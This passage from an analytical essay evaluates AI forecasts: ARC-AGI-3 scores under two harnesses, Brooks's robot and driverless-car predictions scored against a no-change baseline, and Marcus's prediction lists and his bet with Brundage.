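| Provider Adapter harness | about 30% (estimate) | 99.9% |

The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, correcting TNW's own launch coverage. Comparing 99.9% with about 30% would also be fair, but the 30% is only a guess that one of the two people who wrote OpenAI's July article made in *GPT-6 Astra*, an online discussion kibae posted. Both comparisons show a very large improvement in a few months.

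The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a person playing a game doesn't forget every thought after each move. Memory seems to have mattered more than long deliberation. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

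ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that on 96% of levels, Astra, running at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median player who finished the level. That median is easier to match than the scoring baseline, which The Decoder described at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that this is still true of brute-force approaches, but that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out how a game behaves.

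Astra used actions efficiently, but that doesn't show it was efficient in Chollet's full sense, which also counts what a system learned beforehand. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's training resembled these games. The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the 99.9% run covered at most 110 and cost at least $170 per game. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

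### Has Chollet moved the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts means replacing an agreed test with a harder one after somebody passes it, without admitting that they passed. Chollet and ARC Prize have a good defence on timing. They were testing ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on people in November 2024, a month before o3's result, so o3 can't have been the reason for making a new test. The evidence is better for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation showed an early version publicly in summer 2025 and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was still only about 54% at the end of that year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced that ARC-AGI-3 would be released in early 2026.

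Chollet and ARC Prize also admitted each time that a machine had done what the test required. Chollet did so on the day o3 was announced, and ARC Prize wrote that Astra "clears this bar" and called its results a major milestone. A commenter in the discussion that kibae posted quotes Chollet as saying that, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he expected a leading model to master it "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted", and that progress had been about twice as fast as that. Astra was still well short of a perfect score with the Standard harness, but Chollet did not use this to argue that his forecast was still open.

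The better argument against Chollet is that he lowered the value of a pass after it had happened. In 2019 he wrote that ARC could measure a human-like form of general intelligence and that it allowed "fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". In January 2025, a few weeks after o3's result, he described it as the most basic test possible of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He said that failing it showed an almost total inability to adapt, but passing it showed only that a system had some fluid intelligence. A test that allows fair comparisons should also be informative about a machine that does well. He avoided this problem with ARC-AGI-3, since the foundation said at its launch that mastering it would not prove that a system was general AI.

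ARC Prize's claim that its tests are easy for people also needs qualification. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but the average person failed about 40% of them. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but this doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the scoring rule, although OpenAI has an interest in that number being low. A model could therefore match the average person and still appear to be failing. However, the early scores of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were far below the average person's.

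*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a different criticism, warning that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol's results give this some support. It scored over 90% on both sets of grid puzzles but did poorly on the games, even allowing for the harness. But Chollet can cite the same results to defend making a new test, since the games should not have been so hard if high scores on the grid puzzles had shown general intelligence. Researchers are still checking what high scores on the original test mean. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves a puzzle from that test can apply the same rule to closely related cases.

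Chollet's condition for stopping is that nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The foundation described its purpose in much the same way in April 2025, when o3 had just scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so he didn't invent the condition as an excuse after losing. It makes his position refutable in principle, but it doesn't specify how long people have to search or how many people must find a task easy, so a determined designer might always find another.

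How long each test lasts roughly indicates whether such tasks are running out. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to over 90% in a little more than a year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7%, or 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, in less than six months. Scores may have risen faster partly because ARC became famous and companies began to aim at it, which Chollet had allowed for in his forecast. Still, this is better evidence than exists for Marcus's trick questions, because nobody recorded how hard each new failure was to find.

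Alberto writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. In September ARC Prize said it was considering how future tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Most people can't do AI research, so if ARC-AGI-4 requires it, the foundation will have dropped its rule that the tasks must be easy for people. The charge of moving the goalposts will then be much harder to answer.

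## Rodney Brooks's predictions on robots and driverless cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has mostly predicted what people would not yet be able to buy or ride in, whereas Marcus and Chollet looked for tasks that AI systems failed in tests. Brooks ran a research group at MIT, co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and later founded Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots. On 1 January 2018 he published *My Dated Predictions*, a list covering driverless cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. He promised to score it every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, and has published eight annual updates.

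### Three kinds of date

Brooks uses three kinds of date, and gives some events more than one:

- "No earlier than" a year means that the event won't happen before that year begins.
- "By" a year means that it will happen by the end of that year.
- "Not in my lifetime" means that it won't happen before 2050.

A reader asked Brooks to turn his dates into probabilities. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" that no event would happen before its no-earlier-than year. He didn't say how soon after that year he expected each event, so a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never.

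Brooks set the dates by asking how far each technology had already come. He put a technology a long way off if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, or if only prototypes existed. Even a finished product might wait years for customers. His example was IPv6, a system of internet addresses that engineers defined in 1996. By the end of 2017 it carried from under 2% to just over 20% of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks admitted that his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010. He also wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses".

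### His verdicts so far

The table combines verdicts from the annual scorecards and Brooks's July 2026 revision. It leaves out flying cars, electric cars and a few minor items. "Held" means the event didn't happen before the stated year.

| Prediction | Date given | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless cars** | | |
| First taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | Not before 2022 | Held |
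| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major city | Not before 2023 | Held |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | Not before 2023 | Held |
| Taxi services in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Held |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Held, called early |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Not before 2027, by 2031 | First date held, called early; second "in grave danger" |
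| Taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Only appears to have happened |
| Taxis on every street of two dense neighbourhoods | Not before 2035 | Open |
| **Robots and AI** | | |
| Technical press reports the limits of deep learning | By 2018 | Right |
| Popular press reports that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Right |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | Not before 2021 | Wrong, happened sooner |
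| Press and researchers move beyond the Turing test | Not before 2022 | Held |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Not before 2023, by 2027 | Right on both |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration not before 2023, in use 2025 | First held; second too optimistic |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home | Demonstration not before 2026, products not before 2030 and 2035 | First held; rest open |
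| Robot that delivers a package inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | Held; second called early |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Held, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| AI system with a continuing existence like a mouse's | Not before 2030 | Open |
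| Robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not in my lifetime | Open |

Brooks's original list and *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020) give 2022 as the date for the first driverless taxi service, but later scorecards give 2021. This looks like a copying error, and it doesn't affect the score because Brooks waited until January 2022 to call the prediction correct.

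Brooks was right about most of what he predicted for robots and driverless cars, when many prominent people were wrong. Readers in 2018 called him a pessimist. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a chart of twenty forecasts about driverless cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true.

Driverless taxis operate on a small scale. At the end of 2025 Waymo, which began as a Google project, was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. An outside estimate from that August put its fleet at about 1,800 cars. Waymo promised five more cities for 2026, and Brooks expected it to deliver them. Amazon's Zoox operated in small parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas, while Tesla still had employees riding along with its paying customers in Austin. General Motors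 suspended its Cruise taxis in late 2023, after one of them dragged an injured pedestrian, and disbanded the company a year later. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said that sceptics were "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, but Waymo's expansion showed that this was premature.

Home robots are further behind. As of January 2026, Brooks knew of no home robot that could cross a cluttered house and handle a single step. A few laboratories had robots that could help an elderly person with one task, but none that could do several. He had seen no demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from the street through a front door. He says the humanoid robots that dance and somersault in company videos run for only minutes on a battery, can't get up after a fall, and rely on remote operators whenever they handle objects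 in front of an audience.

Brooks has built robots for decades, but he isn't a neutral judge, since he sells wheeled ones. His 2018 prediction about a home demonstration required only that a robot get around "just about any US home". In judging it, he excludes small four-legged robots that scramble over obstacles, because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful. He is probably still right, since he also says that four-legged robots slip and can't open unfamiliar doors, but the prediction should have included safety and usefulness from the start.

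### What he nearly got wrong and what he missed

Brooks says he nearly predicted a date by which Bitcoin would fall to $200. Bitcoin had traded at about $14,000 the day before he published. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in the subject and the price already made no sense to him.

Brooks admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. That growth counts against his view that new hardware always spreads slowly. But in 2018 he had called reusable rockets relatively easy, because engineers had decades of experience with every major component, so his method at least led him in the right direction.

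Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw language models coming. He did not know that the next big thing in AI would be language models, but he had said that it would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that papers about it already existed. The key paper had already come out in June 2017.

He gives himself too much credit here, because the prediction was about something *beyond* deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and language models are such networks. In January 2022 he declined to name a winner because the candidates were "all coming out of the now tradition of deep learning", and by that standard the prediction is still open. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) wrote that he thought people were converging on a mixture of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. He did not settle on language models until 2024.

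His other remarks about AI at that time have held up less well than his dated predictions. Weeks after the release of ChatGPT he told readers to "calm down" and wrote that language models "may find a niche", but that their novelty would wear off. In January 2024 he warned that there might be an AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, "just around the corner". Two years later he said the hype was at its peak. None of these remarks had a deadline, and he hedged the warning with "may", so they can't count against him as a failed dated prediction would.

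### The taxi that wasn't supposed to exist before 2032

Brooks predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area". In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He didn't concede that his prediction had failed, because people help the cars and the cars don't stop wherever a passenger asks.

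In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) describes three groups of people who help driverless cars and their passengers. Customer agents take calls from passengers inside the car. Remote staff can give the car instructions, such as telling it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to the cars to fix small problems, such as a door a passenger left open.

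A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars can depend on remote staff. The cars are built to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from the staff. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. The company said it would change the software so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut. If that works, the staff were partly a precaution, and the cars may need them less than the traffic jams suggested.

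Whether this help disqualifies Waymo depends on what Brooks meant by "driverless" in 2018, when he didn't define it. He mentioned that Waymo had just begun running "actual unoccupied cars" in Phoenix, which suggests that he meant a car with nobody in it. A year later he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". This was before Waymo carried passengers without a driver, so he didn't add this condition to avoid being proved wrong. But Waymo's remote staff don't operate the cars in the ordinary sense. Brooks himself says that they give "high level commands" and that their help isn't the same as a driver taking the wheel.

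He also used "driverless" more loosely until doing so began to count against him. After three rides with Cruise in 2022, he called the service "truly driverless". When Cruise admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time, he wrote "THIS IS NOT DRIVERLESS". Changing his mind was reasonable if he hadn't known about the interventions, but his first description shows that a careful observer in 2022 would apply the word to a car that took him across town with no one else in it.

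The argument about stopping places is weaker. Waymo chooses where to pick Brooks up and rarely drops him at his door, which is on a very steep hill. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay of August 2026, describes a trip on which it left him somewhere else even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. But the 2018 list contrasts "arbitrary" locations with a simpler service that uses marked stops, like a bus, and Waymo clearly belongs in the "arbitrary" category. The list also has a separate prediction, for 2035, about taxis that can use *every* street in a difficult neighbourhood, so a service could satisfy the 2032 prediction without being able to drop Brooks at his door.

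Brooks wrote in 2018 that his driverless-car milestones required a sustainable business. That would be a better defence of this prediction, but he hasn't used it. Waymo was taking in about $350 million a year by late 2025, but that doesn't show it was profitable. If it was losing money, he could say that the prediction still stands. Otherwise, by the wording he published, his prediction was wrong by about eight years.

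Brooks seems to regard the matter as closed. In July 2026 he counted six unsettled predictions about cars, with dates from 2031 to 2045. His table contains seven, and the one he left out is probably the 2032 taxi service.

### "Hemming and hawing"

Brooks calls this kind of verdict "hemming and hawing." Since January 2025 he has allowed himself some of it when an event seems to have happened early but isn't what people had been promised. In the July revision he defends the practice and says he wants to claim accuracy in such cases.

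Brooks gives two examples, driverless taxis and flying cars, and the second is much more convincing. Companies now use "flying car" for electric helicopters that can't drive on a road. In 2018 Brooks specified a vehicle that could go anywhere a car can and needed no pilot's licence, adding "Otherwise it is not a car." Anyone can check that an electric helicopter fails this test, but readers have to take his word for what everyone expected of driverless taxis.

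A reader made a similar complaint in the online discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), and thought Brooks's bar for self-driving was so ambiguous that nothing Waymo did would meet it. The reader also doubted Brooks's belief that people intervene every mile or two. Waymo doesn't publish the figure, so neither of them can prove what it is. Another reader suggested that Brooks put his predictions on a forecasting site, where someone else would judge them.

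In the July revision Brooks drops the long tables, because few of the remaining dates fall soon, and settles seven predictions early. He also loosens the criterion for the 50-city prediction. He says he had meant "really driverless" taxis, but he will now accept services like Waymo's that use remote helpers, as long as no safety driver sits in front. Waymo would still have to go from ten cities at the end of 2026 to fifty by the end of 2027, and it took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents. Brooks is almost certainly right that it won't reach fifty in time.

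The concession therefore doesn't hurt his score. The same concession on the 2032 prediction would remove his main reason for not admitting defeat. If he applied the relaxed criterion throughout, his other taxi verdicts would probably stand. Waymo's early driverless service was in the suburb of Chandler, Arizona, and the company operated in only three cities at the start of 2025, well short of ten. Using one definition for the whole list would lose him a single prediction and make the scorecard much easier to trust.

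### Why "no earlier than" is easier to win

For a product to be in regular use by a given date, engineers must make it work reliably, regulators must allow it, factories must build it, and enough customers must pay for it. If there are five such steps, all independent, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 33% (0.8⁵). A critic who predicts that the product will arrive "no earlier than" a later date is right if any one step is delayed past that date.

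Predictions about capability are riskier for critics than predictions about deployment, because one system only has to succeed once to prove a critic wrong. Scores on the ARC games and the hardest FrontierMath problems went from almost nothing to nearly perfect in little more than a year, but a taxi company can't add forty cities that quickly.

Brooks's predictions about deployment held easily, while those about software had less room to spare. He predicted that battery-electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and they made up less than 8.5% in 2025. That prediction had looked less safe in 2022, when sales grew by 68%. ChatGPT became famous in December 2022, a month before the earliest date he had given for the next big thing in AI, and he admits he was lucky. Robots that handle physical objects stayed behind schedule even in the laboratory, so deployment isn't the only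 difficulty.

Comparing Brooks's predictions with the no-change forecast shows how much of his success came from their form. The next table counts the dates on his whole list, including electric cars and spaceflight, that had passed or that he had judged early by July 2026. It uses his own verdicts and treats "in use 2025" for the conversational agent as a "by" date. It leaves out the disputed 2032 taxi service, a "not in my lifetime" prediction that he judged early, and one trend he said had already begun when he wrote.

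| Type of date | Number settled | Brooks right | No-change forecast right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier than | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| By | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 31 | 27 | 25 |

If each forecast counts as certain, Brooks's average Brier score is 0.13 and the no-change forecast's is 0.19. On the no-earlier-than dates they have to tie, because they make the same claim. Even the prediction he concedes, about investors, is one that the no-change forecast also lost. (Since he was "100% sure", that single failure makes his log score infinite.)

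Brooks beats the baseline only on the "by" dates, and none of his five successes there is about a robot or a driverless car. Two are about press coverage of deep learning, two are about crewed spaceflight, and the doubtful one is about the next big thing. Brooks understood from the start that "by" dates were riskier. In a comment in January 2018, he said he was comfortable with all his predictions and worried only that he had used too many "by" dates.

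The list still has some value. Agreeing with the no-change forecast takes some judgement when executives with billions of dollars to spend are promising the opposite, and anyone who had believed Brooks over them would have been much better informed about driverless cars. How much credit he deserves depends on how late he set each date. His 2018 prediction that no city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022 was fairly safe. He also made the bold prediction that none would have a flexible one before 2032, which is the one he has had to defend.

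A no-earlier-than date can also be far too early without counting as an error. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark both as "not wrong" because he wrote "no earlier than". He does use a separate colour for some predictions that held but where the event still has not happened years later, and he says his list as a whole was slightly too optimistic.

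### Predictions to 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036, which he repeated in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*:

1. Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly instead of running general-purpose programs.
2. Waymo and Zoox will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the US, and how often people have to intervene will decide whether they make a profit.
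3. The dexterity of robots in regular use will remain "pathetic" next to that of human hands, and walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism.
4. Researchers will develop several promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
5. Useful language models will be able to explain which data led to their answers, and other software will keep them "boxed in".

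These predictions will be harder to score than the 2018 list. Brooks says they are about whether things will happen, not when, and he doesn't say how to measure dexterity or what counts as a clear winner. The second is the easiest to prove wrong, because he added "No one else matters." If Tesla or another company is running a large service in 2035 that Brooks accepts as driverless, he will have been wrong about that.

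## Gary Marcus's lists and his bet with Miles Brundage

Gary Marcus, who wrote the trick questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3, has also made predictions that other people can score. He has published a list of tasks he predicts AI won't be able to do in 2029, and lists of forecasts for single years. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. The bet is about what AI can do, whereas most of Brooks's predictions are about deployment.

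### What "hitting a wall" meant

Marcus thinks language models lack a reliable world model and so do badly in situations unlike those in their training data. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), his essay in the magazine Nautilus, gives the example of a Tesla that came upon a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. The car recognized neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over.

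His remedy is to combine neural networks with symbols, which ordinary software and older AI programs manipulate by fixed rules. Researchers call this combination hybrid or neurosymbolic AI. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, whereas a network trained on examples may give wrong answers for numbers unlike those in its training data. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Marcus compared language models to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System One, and classical AI to the slower, deliberate System Two. He thinks AI needs both, but that they won't be enough.

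Marcus's 2022 essay was more cautious than its title, which suggested that progress was about to stop. As a reader of his newsletter pointed out, OpenAI released GPT-4, a significant advance on GPT-3, about a year later. In the essay, Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that the field was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He argued that scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's size, its data and how well it predicts words, might not hold forever, and that predicting words better isn't the same as understanding them. He thought AI would "very likely" need symbols. He gave no date and named no test that future models would fail.

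Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That was its main argument, but it also made riskier claims. It said that larger models were starting to falter on reasoning and common sense, and that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic. Three years later, a language model with no tools gave correct proofs for five olympiad problems. Few people who read the essay in 2022 would have expected that, though the result doesn't refute a narrow claim about size alone, since the improvement also had other causes. His complaint about truthfulness has held up better, because models still make things up.

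Reviewing his record at the start of 2025, Marcus listed the spread of his title phrase, "hitting a wall", among his successes, though its spread is evidence of influence, not accuracy. He added that comments from industry insiders in November and December 2024 appeared to confirm that the gains from pure scaling were running out. But o3's ARC result came that same December. Like Chollet, Marcus may have been right that making models larger was no longer enough, while underestimating how quickly language models would improve by other means.

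### Five tasks for 2029

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. In reply, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions of the same kind, including about things the text only implies;
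3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert;
5. convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of the five. The writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others joined in. By the time Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, was published, the pool had reached $500,000 and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation had offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. Musk didn't respond.

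In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. He was free to change the offer because nobody had accepted it. The five predictions don't mention a single system, so each fails if any AI can do the task in 2029. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five tasks before 2030, which would mean most of the predictions had failed. They gave a 99% chance for the novel and 90% for the proofs.

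Musk made a bolder prediction in April 2024, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it, and reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise the stake to ten million. Musk didn't take that bet either, and Marcus was right about 2025.

### Seven claims about 2024

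In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. At the end of the year he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3. In 2025 he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka reversed each claim, asked whether the original or the reverse was closer to what had happened, and scored each claim from 0 to 1.

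| Claim about 2024 | Habryka's credit | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models such as o3 were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little "moat" (lasting advantage over competitors) | 0.8 | Unclear, since the same companies stayed in the race |
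| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Among the fastest adoption of any technology |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Nvidia, which makes AI chips, earned enormous profits |
| **Total** | **3.25 of 7** | |

Habryka thought a score of four, or at most five, would also be defensible. Marcus called the critique uncharitable. He said he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick when almost everyone thought it was imminent, that companies can try AI without adopting it, and that Habryka had invented his own definition of profit.

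Marcus has a good point about GPT-5. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that it would come out before 2025, and it didn't. But "no massive advance" is the main part of the claim, and o3 surprised even Chollet. On profits, Marcus set chip makers aside in his year-end review, which is a natural reading of a list about AI models. However, he had predicted modest profits split seven to ten ways, and the review said that most of the companies involved had lost money. Half credit for each of these claims would bring his total to a little over four.

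The dispute about adoption is harder to settle. "Modest lasting corporate adoption" could mean that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest part of it would last. Nobody could check the second reading at the end of the year. A prediction of how many companies would be using AI in regular work on a set date would have avoided most of this argument.

### Twenty-five predictions for 2025, and a few for 2026

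Marcus rated seventeen of his predictions for 2025 as high confidence, six as medium and two as low. This was an improvement on the 2024 list, though he gave no probabilities. A year later he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, but he didn't identify the one that failed or grade the other eight.

If "high confidence" meant about 95%, sixteen out of seventeen is very good calibration. But in more than half of those predictions, Marcus said that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak regulation in the United States. In others, he said that AGI wouldn't arrive and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. The no-change forecast would have done about as well. Still, as with Brooks, predicting no change was useful when Musk was promising the opposite.

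One of Marcus's more informative predictions was that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) supports much of this, describing the commercial rollout of agents as lacklustre but their progress in research and coding as enormous. How well he did depends largely on whether coding counts as a narrow use case.

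Marcus predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies began to fall. In his list for 2026, he wrote instead that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the bubble, and that valuations "may go up before they fall", so a rise in 2026 would not prove him wrong.

Marcus described his 2026 list as "six or seven" predictions. He expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027, home robots that were "all demo and very little product", more work on neurosymbolic AI and world models, and a backlash that would make AI an issue in the US midterm elections in November. He has since defended the first prediction against people who say AGI is already here, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. His last prediction was that the list would do worse than the one for 2025, because the field had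 become more open to new ideas.

### A bet at ten to one

Marcus and Brundage published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. They took ten tasks from Marcus's earlier lists and left out anything that needed a robot, such as cooking. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

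A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and may take months. The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if no company has built a product for it. Different systems may do different tasks, and developers may adapt them somewhat, but ten completely separate systems would not be enough.

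Marcus and Brundage later added a note advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and the arithmetic supports that advice. If p is the probability that AI manages eight tasks, Marcus's expected gain in dollars is 20,000(1 − p) − 2,000p, which is positive whenever p is below 20/22, or about 91%. Accepting the bet showed only that he thought the probability was lower than that. Someone who gave AI an 85% chance should also have wanted his side of the bet.

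Brundage needed a chance of winning above 91% to expect to come out ahead. If the ten tasks were independent and equally difficult, he would have had to give each one, including making Nobel-caliber discoveries, about an 89% chance. He may have been less sure, since both men said they wanted to contribute to public discussion rather than make money. They also promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so the winner gains the right to choose where all $22,000 goes. This doesn't change the break-even point, because Brundage risks control of his $20,000 to gain control of Marcus's $2,000. But he was clearly optimistic. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting, "very roughly", something superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027.

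In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average. Forecasters on the same site expected AI to do most of the five tasks on Marcus's 2022 list before 2030. The forecasts differ partly because the 2030 deadline is later than the bet's and because Marcus and Brundage added three tasks about prize-winning work to the bet.

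### The ten tasks in October 2026

The judges will have to interpret at least one important word or phrase in every task.

| | Task | Wording open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film and answer questions about it | "know when to laugh" |
| 2 | Do the same for a new novel | "reliably" |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries up to New York Times standards | "engaging", "obvious hallucinations" |
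| 4 | Learn the basics of a new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | "almost any" game |
| 5 | Write legal briefs without inventing cases | "cogent, persuasive" |
| 6 | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | "reliably", "non-expert user" |
| 7 | Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| 8 | Write screenplays | "Oscar-caliber" |
| 9 | Make scientific discoveries | "paradigm-shifting", "Nobel-caliber" |
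| 10 | Convert proofs into a form software can check | "arbitrary" |

The evidence is best for video games, because of GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Pokémon result that Cotra reported. In 2022 Marcus pointed to a contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries at NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time. He thought deep learning often struggled with that kind of novelty, and Astra's scores suggest it now does so much less. But the ARC games are small and turn-based, and "almost any" new game would include fast ones in large three-dimensional worlds.

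Taylor judged that AI could "perhaps" already pass the novel-reading task at the end of 2025. The film task is harder because the system has to follow pictures, sound and comic timing as well as words. The film also has to be one that nobody has reviewed yet, or the system might repeat what reviewers wrote. Even a person who has just watched a complicated thriller gets some of the plot wrong, so the result in both tasks may depend on how many wrong answers the judges will tolerate from a system that is supposed to be reliable.

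The biography and legal brief tasks depend on whether AI can avoid making things up. The budget helps Brundage here, since a million dollars pays for a lot of checking before the work is submitted. A program connected to a legal database can easily confirm that a case exists, though confirming that the case supports the argument is harder. The wording of the biography and obituary task also helps him, because it rules out only "obvious" hallucinations that lack a reliable source. Both tasks look feasible by the end of 2027, but a single invented case could fail a brief.

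Marcus and Brundage have already made the proof task easier. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to "arbitrary" proofs because a proof may rely on earlier work that nobody has yet translated into a form that software can check. After he discussed this with Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, it was limited to proofs that rely on existing libraries of machine-checkable mathematics, or on a few extra pages. The number of extra pages is undecided. The AI must succeed on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that converts 90% of such papers correctly would have only a 12% chance of passing (0.9²⁰), and it would need to convert nearly 97% correctly to have an even chance. The machine-checked answers to open questions that Cotra mentioned suggest that this accuracy may be within reach, but somebody chose which of those answers to report, whereas the judges will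 pick the 20 papers.

On the coding task, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Observer reports. Anthropic later put the figure for May at over 80% of the code it merged. Both figures come from the company that sells the tool, and they measure how much code AI writes, not how many bugs it contains. A study summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents produce more code without producing more finished software, because people have to review it. The need for review suggests that the code isn't reliably free of bugs. Experienced programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug either. If the judges read "bug-free" literally, this may be one of the hardest tasks on the list, although Marcus and Brundage asked only for the abilities of a human expert.

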